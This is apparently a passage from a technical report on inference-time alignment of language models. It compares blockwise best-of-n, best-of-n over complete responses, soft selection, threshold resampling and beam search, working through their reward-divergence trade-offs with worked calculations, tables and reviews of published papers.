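The effective number grows exponentially, as Beirami and colleagues suggest, but more slowly than n^m. Once it is large, each further round multiplies it by about 2.6 with six candidates per round, 1.9 with four and 1.2 with two. The resulting smaller divergence bound is not an advantage in itself, because it reflects weaker selection. In the earlier example with independent blocks, three rounds of four candidates matched the average reward of best-of-17, and their divergence bounds are also close, at 1.91 and 1.89 nats respectively.

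## The case for short blocks

The close match between three rounds of four candidates and best-of-17 also holds with more rounds. When a response's reward is the sum of independent contributions from its blocks, selecting after each block gives almost the same reward at a given divergence as selecting among complete responses, but needs far fewer candidates. This saving grows quickly with the divergence. The case for short blocks depends on real responses being close enough to this ideal for much of the saving to remain.

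### Sixteen independent blocks

Suppose a response consists of 16 independent blocks, each with a reward drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the response's reward is the sum of the block rewards. The prefix scorer measures exactly how much reward each candidate block will add. The base model's average reward is zero, so a steered model's average reward is also its gain. The figures for this example are original calculations, not published measurements. Ties never occur here, so the divergence formula is exact instead of an upper limit.

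The best of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03. Blockwise selection with four candidates gains that amount on average in each of 16 blocks, for a total of 16.5. Its divergence from the base model is 16 × 0.636 = 10.2 nats.

Best-of-4 over complete responses generates the same amount of text but gains much less reward. The sum of 16 independent block rewards has a standard deviation of only 4, because good and bad blocks largely cancel out. The best of four responses therefore gains 4 × 1.03 = 4.1, or about 0.26 per block, at a divergence of 0.64 nats.

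Those two results are at very different divergences, so they don't show which method has the better trade-off. To reach a divergence of 10.2 nats, best-of-n needs about 72,000 complete responses. The best of that many draws is on average 4.31 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 17.2. At equal divergence, best-of-n is therefore slightly better than blockwise selection, but it generates 18,000 times as much text.

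At a divergence of K = 10.18, no method can gain more than σ√(2K) = 18.0 in reward, where σ = 4. The steered model reaches this limit by raising the average reward of every block by 1.13 and leaving the spread unchanged. Blockwise selection with four candidates achieves 91% of the limit, and best-of-72,000 achieves 96%.

The table also includes intermediate cases, in which each selection covers several of the 16 blocks, and two cases at a lower divergence. L is the response length.

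| Rounds m | Candidates n | Divergence (nats) | Gain | Tokens generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 3.09 | 9.0 | 2L | 32 |
| 1 | 59 | 3.09 | 9.3 | 59L | 59 |
| 16 | 4 | 10.18 | 16.5 | 4L | 64 |
| 4 | 34 | 10.22 | 16.8 | 34L | 136 |
| 2 | 441 | 10.18 | 17.0 | 441L | 882 |
| 1 | about 72,000 | 10.18 | 17.2 | 72,000L | 72,000 |

In this model, block length greatly affects compute but hardly changes the trade-off between gain and divergence. At a divergence of about 10.2 nats, the amount of generated text varies by a factor of 18,000 across the table, while the gain varies by less than 5%.

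The curve barely changes because best-of-n is nearly optimal at every n. With normal rewards, a single selection achieves between 91% and 96% of the largest possible gain for its divergence, for n from 2 to 72,000. Repeating the selection over m independent blocks multiplies both the actual gain and the largest possible gain by m, so the percentage stays the same.

Using more rounds reduces the compute needed to reach a given divergence. Reaching K nats in m equal rounds takes about e^(1 + K/m) candidates per round, once that number is reasonably large. Because m divides K in the exponent, even a second round cuts the requirement at about 10.2 nats from 72,000 candidates to 441 per round. At 3.09 nats the saving is smaller, and 16 rounds reduce generation by a factor of 30.

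Best-of-n over complete responses would need about 30,000 samples to match the blockwise reward gain of 16.5, at a divergence of 9.3 nats. Short blocks achieve the same reward with about 0.9 nats more divergence but roughly 7,500 times less generated text.

### Why complete sequences need exponentially many candidates

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives general results for additive rewards, but it reverses the usual terms. Its "blockwise" sampling draws complete sequences of m symbols and keeps one, which is ordinary best-of-n. Its "symbolwise" sampling selects at every symbol, which is blockwise best-of-n with the shortest possible block. The descriptions below call these "complete-sequence selection" and "per-symbol selection".

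The analysis covers the special case described earlier, with m independent symbols and a reward averaged over them. It also assumes that all symbols come from one distribution and that each has a reward between 0 and 1.

The first result concerns an ideal steered model, which achieves the best possible trade-off by multiplying each sequence's base-model probability by exp(reward/t), where t is a temperature, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Since the reward is an average over m symbols, the exponential splits into one factor per symbol. Reweighting complete sequences at temperature t is therefore the same as reweighting each symbol separately at temperature mt. If the system could compute these distributions exactly, block length would make no difference. Short and long blocks give different results only because the system has to work with a limited number of samples.

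The analysis of complete-sequence selection relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to differ from its mean. The chance that one sequence beats the base model's average reward μ by at least ε is at most exp(−2mε²). The chance that any of n sequences does so is at most n times as large. An operator therefore needs on the order of e^(2mε²) sequences before such a gain becomes likely. Proposition 1 in the paper states that, for any α greater than 1, the chance of a gain above √(α ln n/(2m)) goes to zero as n grows.

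A fair coin shows how quickly the requirement grows. Heads has a reward of 1 and tails 0, so sequences score 0.5 on average, and the aim is to find one that scores at least 0.7. These figures are original calculations.

| Symbols m | Hoeffding estimate e^(2mε²) | Sequences drawn per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 17 |
| 50 | 55 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 3,000 | about 25,000 |

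Per-symbol selection avoids this growth. A symbol is tails only if all n candidates are tails, so with rewards of 0 and 1 the average reward rises to

p = 1 − (1−μ)^n.

Two candidates per symbol give 0.75 for the coin, however long the sequence is. In general, a gain of ε takes ln(1−μ−ε)/ln(1−μ) candidates, which doesn't depend on the sequence length m. Longer sequences are also more reliable, because their average tends to be closer to p. The chance that the average falls at least δp below p is at most exp(−δ²mp/2). The paper prints this shortfall as δ/m instead of δp, which is too small for the inequality to hold, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

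Selecting one symbol at a time still increases divergence from the base model. Any method that raises the average of 100 fair coin flips from 0.5 to 0.7 produces at least 8.2 nats of divergence, and this minimum is proportional to the number of flips. Best-of-n on a single block produces less than ln n nats, so n must grow exponentially with the block length m to maintain a fixed gain per symbol.

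The number of complete responses needed grows exponentially with length only when an operator wants every part of a response to improve by a set amount, which limits the argument for short blocks. An operator who instead fixes the total divergence needs no more candidates for a long response than for a short one. About 54 candidates give a bound of 3 nats on the divergence at any length.

A further theorem covers soft selection, which draws the winner at random and favours higher scores instead of always taking the highest. It bounds how many candidates bring the sampled distribution close to the ideal reweighted one. Let v be the variance of the weight exp(reward/temperature) for a single symbol, divided by the square of its mean. The weights of independent symbols multiply, so the corresponding quantity for a complete sequence is (1+v)^m − 1, and the remaining divergence is at most

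ln( 1 + ((1+v)^m − 1)/n ).

The published proof replaces (1+v)^m − 1 with v^m, which is correct only for a single symbol. When v is below 1, this would imply that longer sequences need fewer candidates. The corrected expression grows exponentially with m for every positive v, as the paper claims. For the coin with a temperature of 1 per symbol, v is 0.21. Coming within 0.1 nats of the ideal takes about 201 complete sequences when m = 16 and about 2.4 billion when m = 100. With per-symbol selection, about 35 and 214 candidates per symbol are enough for the same lengths, even though the errors of all the symbols add up.

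### Six candidates against fifty

Mudgal and colleagues tested frequent selection on a task where the reward depends only on the length of the response. The base model, a small Google language model called PaLM 2-XXS, wrote replies to Reddit conversations. The reward for a reply of T tokens was ln(T/1024), which rises with length and reaches zero at 1,024 tokens. They chose length because anyone can measure it exactly, so neither noise in a reward model nor over-optimisation could distort the comparison.

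An earlier version of the paper gives the block length as 32 tokens. With six candidates per block and the CD-Q scorer, blockwise selection produced replies with very similar length and divergence to those from best-of-50, while generating about an eighth as much text.

The two methods also had the best trade-off curves in the experiment. Mudgal and colleagues compared them with three methods that retrain the model: PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO and IPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Token reweighting with the same scorer beat all three but did not match blockwise selection. Blockwise selection did much worse when it used CD-FUDGE as the scorer instead.

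The normal-reward model predicts this kind of match. The published divergences imply about three rounds of selection. Choosing among six candidates for each of three independent blocks would gain 3.80, and choosing once among 50 complete three-block responses would gain 3.90 at nearly the same divergence.

The saving depends on the number of candidates per block and the number of rounds, though Beirami and colleagues put it at a factor of ten in general. With three rounds, it is roughly four times with four candidates per block, eight times with six and ten times with seven. Adding rounds at the same n increases the saving much faster than adding candidates does, as the example with 16 blocks showed.

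### Is length too easy?

Length is an unusually convenient reward because it has three properties that helpfulness lacks. Every block that doesn't end the reply adds tokens, later blocks can't remove them, and the scorer can detect directly whether a candidate has ended.

The task may require little judgement, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the base model ends its reply within any given block with probability 0.83, and the scorer only ranks unfinished candidates above finished ones. With six candidates, the reply stops only when all six end, which has a probability of 0.83⁶ = 0.33 in each round. The average reply is then 3.06 blocks long, the length implied by the published divergences. The longest of 50 complete replies from the same base model would average 3.04 blocks. A scorer that only detects the end of a reply could therefore reproduce the match, although the actual stopping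 probability may have been different and varied from block to block.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for the arithmetic of repeated selection, but it does little to show that a scorer can judge unfinished text. In the same paper, blockwise selection did not match best-of-n's trade-off curve on helpfulness and summarisation.

Short blocks can also save compute when the reward is all or nothing rather than additive, because the system can discard a mistake before building on it. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the base model gets each one right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. A complete solution is then correct once in 1,024 attempts, so best-of-4 succeeds 0.4% of the time. If a scorer can recognise a wrong step as soon as it appears, choosing among four candidates at each step succeeds (15/16)^10, or 52%, of the time. Best-of-n over complete solutions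 would need about 760 samples to match that.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives reasoning as a practical example of this. Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, so a reasoning step can be treated as a symbol. The analogy holds only if the scorer can judge a step when it appears and a correct step doesn't make later ones harder.

Blockwise selection has also worked on rewards much more complicated than length. Son and colleagues used it on datasets with up to ten objectives, and their method consistently beat its baselines on win rate and on worst-case reward, the reward on the objective where a response does worst. They trained their scorers on the final rewards of complete responses, as CD-FUDGE does, so good results did not require the scorer that worked best for length. These results support blockwise selection in general,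 but they don't separate the effect of short blocks from that of the rest of the method.

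## The case for long blocks

Blockwise selection did as well as best-of-n when the reward was response length, but it has done worse with rewards that are harder to measure. One theoretical explanation is that best-of-n over complete responses already comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate any method can reach at a given divergence. Selecting more often at the same divergence can therefore raise the win rate by at most one point, but it can lower it by much more.

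### The tilted distribution

The best possible trade-off curve comes from the ideal steered model of the previous section, which is known as the tilted distribution:

φ(y) = p(y) × exp(λ·r(y)) / Z.

Here λ sets the strength of the steering, as in token reweighting, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

A short calculation shows why no other distribution does better. For any steered model π, writing out the logarithms gives

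λ × (average reward of π) − KL(π ‖ p) = ln Z − KL(π ‖ φ).

Z does not depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only if π is the tilted distribution. Any other model with the same divergence from the base model as the tilted distribution therefore has a lower average reward.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* uses the same identity to show that a near-optimal method must produce nearly the same distribution as φ. If a method diverges no further from the base model than φ does, and its average reward is ε lower than φ's, then its divergence from φ is at most λε nats.

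Computing φ exactly would require the reward of every possible response, but best-of-n produces very similar output using the rewards of only n responses.

### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at reward quantile v by n·v^(n−1), while tilting multiplies it by exp(λr)/Z. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when all rewards are distinct, the two agree exactly only if the reward has a maximum and the gap between that maximum and a response's reward is exponentially distributed. In that case, halving the quantile always lowers the reward by the same amount. The length reward ln(T/1024) would come very close to this form if every length up to 1,024 tokens were equally likely.

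Win rate gives a more general result, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, start from the fact that a response at quantile v beats a random base-model response with probability v. A steered model's win rate is thus the average quantile of its responses. The best possible win rate comes from tilting by the quantile, with the factor exp(c·v), and equals

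e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c,

where c sets the divergence. Best-of-n falls short of this by less than one percentage point at n = 2, and by even less for larger n. The table gives values calculated from their formulas.

| Candidates n | Divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Best possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

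The proof assumes that every response has a different reward and that rewards vary continuously, which is a good approximation when each response is improbable. It assumes nothing about how a response's parts contribute to its reward, so the limit also applies to blockwise selection. At any divergence in the table, blockwise selection could beat best-of-n by at most 0.9 percentage points if the reward model is also the judge. The same theorem shows that each blockwise selection is nearly optimal for its block, but a series of them need not be nearly optimal for the whole response.

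Win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves the main result for average reward. It assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Under these assumptions, if the number of candidates grows as n = e^(δL), where L is the length and δ is the divergence budget per token, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution, divided by L, goes to zero.

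This theorem is a weaker argument for long blocks than it first appears. With a budget of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response already needs about 22,000 candidates. Its assumptions are also close to those under which short blocks work well, as in the earlier example with 16 independent blocks.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* later relaxed the assumption of independence, proving the same equivalence when each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, so it can't include a penalty for contradicting something said several paragraphs earlier. The number of candidates also still grows exponentially with length.

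Best-of-n can also be nearly optimal for short outputs and modest n. In simulations with randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* reports a divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the small case with three outcomes, the fewest for which best-of-n can differ from the optimal tilt. With only two reward levels, as in the coin example, any reweighting that favours the better outcome is a tilt, so best-of-n is exactly optimal. In the three-outcome example, the base model produces the worst, middle and best outcomes with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The rewards printed with it fit a different order of probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the table below recalculates the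 n = 2 case from the stated probabilities.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-2 | 9% | 72% | 19% | 62.6% |
| Optimal tilt at the same divergence | 12% | 65% | 24% | 63.2% |

Best-of-2 chooses the middle outcome noticeably more often than the optimal tilt does, but its win rate is only 0.6 percentage points lower. Beirami and colleagues found that the full trade-off curves were also very close.

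### Helpfulness, summarisation and block size

Mudgal and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. For dialogue, they trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model, reward model and prefix scorers were all versions of PaLM 2-XXS. The steered models replied to Reddit conversations, and a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each reply with one from the base model. This test is harder than the one in the theory because the judge is not the reward model that guided the selection.

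Token reweighting did little better than the retrained baselines. Blockwise selection improved the replies substantially with either prefix scorer, and the CD-Q version clearly beat PPO and IPO, but neither version matched best-of-n.

The summarisation task used Reddit posts, a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries, and PaLM 2-L again as the judge. Mudgal and colleagues compared only three methods on this task. Best-of-n performed best, followed by blockwise selection with CD-Q and then IPO.

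A third experiment varied the block length on the dialogue task. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same stated divergence, but the stated figures are upper bounds and may overstate divergence more for short blocks than for long ones. Mudgal and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens because they expected longer blocks to lose the efficiency gain over best-of-n.

The paper plots these results as curves, but its captions and text give one useful data point. With 32 candidates per block, blockwise selection reached a win rate of about 0.7 at a stated divergence of about 5 nats. Each selection among 32 candidates adds at most 2.5 nats, so the average reply had about two blocks. If these blocks had 32 tokens, as in the length experiment, many replies would have fit in a single 64-token block, making the method close to best-of-n at that length.

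At 5 nats, an optimal method judged by its own reward model would win 99.8% of comparisons. Best-of-n falls short of the optimum by less than one percentage point, which matters little when an outside judge prefers the steered reply only 70% of the time.

The comparison with best-of-n also changes both the block length and the scorer. Best-of-n used the reward model itself, while blockwise selection used a prefix scorer that was less accurate even on complete replies. The block-length experiment is cleaner evidence because it changed the block length within a single method, but it covers one task and one small model from 2023. Blockwise selection also doesn't always do worse than best-of-n. In one of the transfer tests mentioned earlier, the CD-Q scorer matched best-of-n on this dialogue task when it steered PaLM 2-XS.

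### What a longer block protects against

A prefix scorer has to predict the part of the response that the base model hasn't written yet. With 32-token blocks and a 256-token response, seven eighths of the response is unwritten at the first selection. When each block is a complete response, the scorer can use the actual reward.

Long blocks help most when a fault shows up late. Suppose one opening in five commits the response to a mistake, such as promising three reasons when only two exist, and the prefix scorer can't distinguish these openings from sound ones. Blockwise selection then keeps a faulty opening 20% of the time, however many candidates it samples, and every later candidate continues from that opening. Best-of-4 over complete responses fails only if all four contain the mistake, which happens 0.16% of the time. A block shorter than the whole response can also prevent this if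 it extends past the point where the fault becomes visible.

A perfect prefix scorer would recognise the faulty openings but could still choose badly, as in the earlier example, where the reward is 0.6 after opening A and either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal probability, after opening B. This report's own calculations for that example assume that the base model starts with A or B equally often, each response has two blocks, n = 4, and the system breaks ties at random.

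| | Average reward | True divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.575 | 0 |
| Blockwise selection with exact values | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Best-of-4 over complete responses | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Both methods generate the same amount of text and diverge from the base model by nearly the same amount, but best-of-4 gains more than five times as much reward. Blockwise selection almost always keeps A, while best-of-4 finds a response with a reward of 0.9 in 68% of cases.

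To match the tilted distribution, the prefix scorer would instead need to predict the average of exp(λ × future reward) over everything the base model might write next. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* derives a way to produce this distribution one token at a time, in which the weight of each candidate token includes this average. The average gives extra weight to the best continuations. With λ = 5, it is 20 for opening A and 46 for opening B, so the optimal model favors B even though B's average reward is lower. Scorers that predict average reward, such as CD-Q and CD-FUDGE, would wrongly rank A above B even if their predictions were perfect.

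In principle, short blocks could reach the optimal curve, but only with a different score and a softer selection rule. Best-of-n comes close to that curve by selecting only after the rewards are known.

### The price in candidates

One objection is that best-of-n needs many more candidates to provide this protection. At the stated divergence of 5 nats in the dialogue experiment, blockwise selection used 32 candidates per block. Best-of-n would need about 400 complete replies for the same bound, or roughly 13 times as much generated text. An operator with only enough compute for 32 complete replies can't reach that divergence with best-of-n.

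This price matters mainly when the base model rarely writes an acceptable response. For a modest improvement in typical replies, complete responses are affordable.

Training can also remove the repeated sampling, because a model trained to imitate best-of-n writes only one response per prompt. Gui and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained the model to imitate best-of-8. Their method, BoNBoN, raises the probability of the best response and adjusts the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst responses to match the ratio under best-of-n. On dialogue and summarisation, the trained model had a better trade-off between win rate and unwanted changes than models trained with DPO or IPO. At comparable win rates, those two methods could nearly double the average length of a response.

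This solution gives up the main convenience of selection at generation time, because a new reward or a different n needs another training run.

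## The case for adaptive blocks and softer selection

The arguments for short and long blocks both rely on the operator fixing B and n in advance and the system always keeping the highest-scoring candidate. Neither is necessary. A system can choose a candidate at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, or keep sampling until a candidate is good enough. It can also sample more candidates for some parts of the response than for others, or carry several unfinished responses forward at once. These changes can save compute or improve the trade-off curve, but some of them remove the guarantee on divergence.

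### Drawing the winner at random

Always keeping the top candidate can shift the output over a negligible difference in score, as in the earlier example of two tokens with values of 0.40 and 0.41. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes a gentler rule. The system samples n candidates as usual, then draws one of them with probability proportional to

exp(reward/t),

where the temperature t is the inverse of the steering strength λ. As t approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n. As t grows, it becomes a uniform draw, which gives back the base model. At t = 0.5, the rarer of the two tokens would keep a probability of about 20% instead of rising to 59%. With the four bread openings, scored 0.63, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.24, a temperature of 0.1 would keep the first opening 68% of the time and the others 23%, 8% and 1% of the time.

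With unlimited candidates, soft best-of-n produces exactly the tilted distribution. With n candidates, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

ln(1 + v/n),

where v measures the spread of the weights exp(reward/t), as in the earlier theorem on soft selection. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Low temperatures need many more candidates, because a few rare responses then carry most of the weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, v is at most 0.27 at t = 1, but it can reach 13 at t = 0.25 and about 5,500 at t = 0.1.

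The paper illustrates the method with three possible responses, which have base-model probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The table gives original calculations for this case, and its last column shows the average reward of the tilted distribution with the same divergence from the base model.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Average reward | Divergence (nats) | Largest possible reward |
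|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Best-of-4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 0.239 | 0.42 | 0.318 |
| Soft best-of-4, t = 0.25 | 59% | 24% | 16% | 0.184 | 0.10 | 0.185 |

Best-of-4 uses only the ranking, so it puts half the probability on the middle response, which is hardly better than the worst. It achieves 66% of the largest possible gain for its divergence, while the soft version achieves 99%. The soft version still gains less reward, because always keeping the best of the four candidates gives the highest reward they allow. The soft version would need more than four samples to match best-of-4's reward.

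Soft best-of-4 is close to the optimal curve here, but far from the point on the curve with the same temperature. The tilted distribution at t = 0.25 has an average reward of 0.464, and its divergence from soft best-of-4 is 0.35 nats. The theorem bounds this divergence at 0.79 nats for four candidates, since v = 4.84, and guarantees a divergence below 0.05 nats only with at least 95 candidates. With few candidates, an operator can't infer the strength of the steering from the temperature.

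The 1/n rate is an upper bound on the gap. For a fair coin at t = 1, direct calculation gives a gap of 0.030 nats with two candidates and 0.0066 with four. Doubling the candidates therefore cuts the gap by more than a factor of four, where a 1/n rate would only halve it, although the paper presents a two-outcome example as attaining that rate.

The paper contains no language-model experiments, so the only divergences it reports are for small examples like this one. The blockwise bound still holds when every block uses soft selection, because no rule for picking one of n candidates can exceed the single-selection limit. The bound will often be loose. For four candidates, it allows 0.64 nats per block, compared with 0.10 in the example.

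The benefit of softer selection depends on the rewards. The example has one rare response that is far better than the rest, which is the worst case for a method that uses only ranks. If every response is improbable and only the win rate matters, best-of-n is already within one percentage point of the optimum. Softer selection also doesn't correct a prefix scorer that predicts only average reward.

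### Sampling until a candidate is good enough

Best-of-n draws all n candidates even if the first is excellent. The alternative is to set a threshold and draw until a response reaches it, which Beirami and colleagues analyse under the name "rewind-and-repeat". If a base-model response reaches the threshold with probability w, the system needs 1/w draws on average. Every response above the threshold becomes 1/w times as likely and the rest become impossible, so the divergence is exactly

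ln(1/w).

The steered response beats every base-model response below the threshold and wins half of the comparisons with those above it. Its win rate is therefore 1 − w/2.

The table compares this with best-of-4, assuming that no two responses tie. The last row shows a combination of the two methods, in which the system stops at the first response in the top quarter, or keeps the best of four if none qualifies.

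| | Average draws | Divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| Threshold with the same divergence | 1.9 | 0.64 | 73.5% |
| Threshold with the same win rate | 2.5 | 0.92 | 80.0% |
| Threshold with the same draws | 4 | 1.39 | 87.5% |
| Top quarter, or best of four | 2.7 | 0.62 | 78.8% |

A threshold treats all passing responses alike, which wastes divergence on those that barely pass, but it saves draws by stopping at the first one that passes. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n gives more reward for a given divergence, while resampling gives more for a given amount of compute. They suggest combining the two. The combination in the last row is attractive because it uses about a third fewer draws than best-of-4 and loses only 1.2 percentage points of win rate. However, its draws have to happen one after another, while best-of-n can generate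 its candidates in parallel.

Resampling also makes the divergence easy to measure. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the system accepts the M-th draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. A response accepted at the first draw gives an estimate of 0, and one accepted at the fourth gives 1.83. An operator can measure the divergence by averaging these estimates over many responses, without computing any probabilities.

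CARDS, the method from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, ends a segment where the base model is uncertain about the next token, on the assumption that such points separate units of meaning. It then scores the text so far and resamples the segment if the score is below a threshold, which can vary between segments. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* describes how such methods are commonly refined to sometimes accept a segment that scores below the threshold, and to stop after T attempts and keep the best candidate so far.

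The proof of the blockwise theorem can be adapted to CARDS, although the theorem itself assumes a fixed segment length and a fixed number of draws, and CARDS fixes neither. The text alone determines where each segment ends, so a response splits into segments in only one way. If each segment is capped at T draws, stopping early is one more rule for picking from those draws, so no segment can diverge more than best-of-T allows. The bound becomes the average number of segments times (ln T − (T−1)/T). With a strict threshold and no cap, the sums 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), where M is the number of draws a segment took, would add up over the segments to an estimate of the true divergence instead of an upper bound.

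Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested CARDS as a baseline for their method. With Llama 3.1 8B, CARDS took 26% to 46% as long to run as best-of-64 and scored one to two percentage points lower on two reasoning tests. Their main results cover task performance and running time, not divergence.

### Spending more effort on some parts than on others

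*Adaptive Blockwise Search* keeps the block length fixed and changes the number of candidates from block to block. Its preferred schedule starts with many candidates and reduces the number by a constant factor after each block. For example, over four blocks, the schedules [3, 3, 3, 3] and [6, 3, 2, 1] both sample 12 candidates in total, but the second samples half of them for the first block.

The paper tested eight models on four datasets: two for harmlessness, one for positive film reviews and one for grade-school mathematics. GPT-4.1 was the judge. At the same compute budget, the decaying schedule had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The largest margin was 23.6 percentage points, for Mistral-7B on mathematics. This comparison changes both the block length and the schedule, so it can't isolate the schedule's effect.

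A second experiment separates the two by comparing schedules within a version that keeps several paths, on one of the harmlessness datasets. For all four models, the decaying schedule beat the uniform one by 1.7 to 5.4 points, and the uniform schedule beat one that grew from block to block. The decaying schedule therefore helps, but by much less than the largest margins over best-of-30.

The paper explains this by the greater choice available in the opening. On 50 prompts, the variance of the reward model's scores among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. The falling variance doesn't fully explain the result. If the blocks made independent, normally distributed contributions to the reward, with variances that fell in this way, the uniform schedule would gain about 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations of the first block's contribution,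 and the decaying schedule [6, 3, 2, 1] only 2.2 to 2.3. For the decaying schedule to do better, the opening must also affect what the later blocks can achieve. That is plausible for harmful requests, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses.

The blockwise bound extends to a preset schedule by adding up each round's limit for its own number of candidates. The bound is 1.73 nats for the uniform schedule above and 1.58 for the decaying one. Beyond three candidates, each additional one adds less to a round's limit than the one before, so concentrating candidates in a few blocks tends to lower the total. The paper's main results include perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model, but not KL divergence, and fluent text can still be far from what the base model would usually write.

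Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, intervene only where the base model is uncertain. At every position, their system computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. If the entropy is above a threshold, the system reweights the most probable tokens; otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual.

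Hu and colleagues compared this rule with intervening at random positions, only at the start of the response, or where the model's attention reached far back. The entropy rule worked best overall. Intervening only at the start was competitive on safety prompts when few tokens were steered, but it soon stopped improving and did worse on helpfulness. This suggests that some of the decaying schedule's success comes from tasks where the opening matters most.

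Performance peaked with 20% to 80% of tokens steered, and steering the rest either didn't help or made performance worse. In most settings, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the compute. An independent reward model scored the responses, and a check with GPT-4o showed the same relative trends. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is an imperfect signal, because an uncertain position may not matter and a nearly certain token may have large effects later.

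The blockwise theorem doesn't apply to this method, because the system reweights probabilities instead of selecting among n samples. The operator doesn't need a bound, though, because the system has the probabilities before and after reweighting and can compute the exact divergence at each steered token. Unsteered tokens add no divergence. The main results report reward and compute use but not this divergence.

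Hu and colleagues argue that sparse steering better preserves the base model's distribution. A small calculation suggests that sparse steering reduces compute much more than it reduces divergence. Suppose two tokens have values that differ by 1, and the steering strength is 1. If the tokens are equally likely, reweighting adds 0.11 nats of divergence. If the better token has a probability of only 1%, reweighting adds 0.01 nats, because it barely changes a distribution that is already nearly certain. If one position in five is evenly split and the rest are split 99 to 1 in this way, skipping the nearly certain positions avoids 80% of the interventions but only about 26% of the divergence.

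### Keeping several paths alive

Chunk-level beam search, the method of Zhou and colleagues described earlier, keeps W partial responses with K continuations each, so it can keep an opening that blockwise best-of-n would discard. TreeBoN also grows a tree of partial responses and uses a reward model to prune the weak branches. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes a related randomised method by Puri and colleagues, which keeps n partial responses and resamples all n after each reasoning step, with probabilities that depend on their scores.

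*Adaptive Blockwise Search* gives some evidence that extra paths help. With a decaying schedule on the harmlessness dataset, keeping several paths instead of one raised the win rate for all four models, by 1.4 to 9.7 points. The paper equalised compute across schedules for the multi-path version, but it doesn't establish that the multi-path and single-path versions used the same budget. Its "Tree-BON" baseline is its own uniform beam search, so these results don't test the original TreeBoN.

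The blockwise theorem fails when W is greater than 1. Its proof treats each round as a separate selection among independent draws from the same text, but a beam search can keep an opening through the first round and drop it later because of how its continuations turned out. A cruder limit still holds. Over m rounds, the search samples any particular response at most W × K^m times as often, on average, as a single draw from the base model would. The divergence is therefore at most

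ln W + m ln K.

This bound is 6.2 nats with two paths, four continuations per path and four rounds. Single-path selection among eight candidates generates the same amount of text and has a bound of 4.8 nats. Beam search may diverge less in practice, but the theorem does not give it a comparably tight bound.

Lin and Zhang compared chunk-level beam search with other methods on the 8-billion-parameter model. The safety test used harmful requests under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge. The last column gives the running time for 100 MMLU-Pro questions.

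| | Successful attacks | Helpfulness score | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 91.8% | 50.3% | 528 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 8.39 | 90.5% | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| Gradient-guided method | 26.2% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% | 367 |

Beam search was slower than best-of-64 here and scored no better on any of the four tests. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, beam search did better on the safety test and ARC-Challenge but worse on helpfulness and MMLU-Pro.

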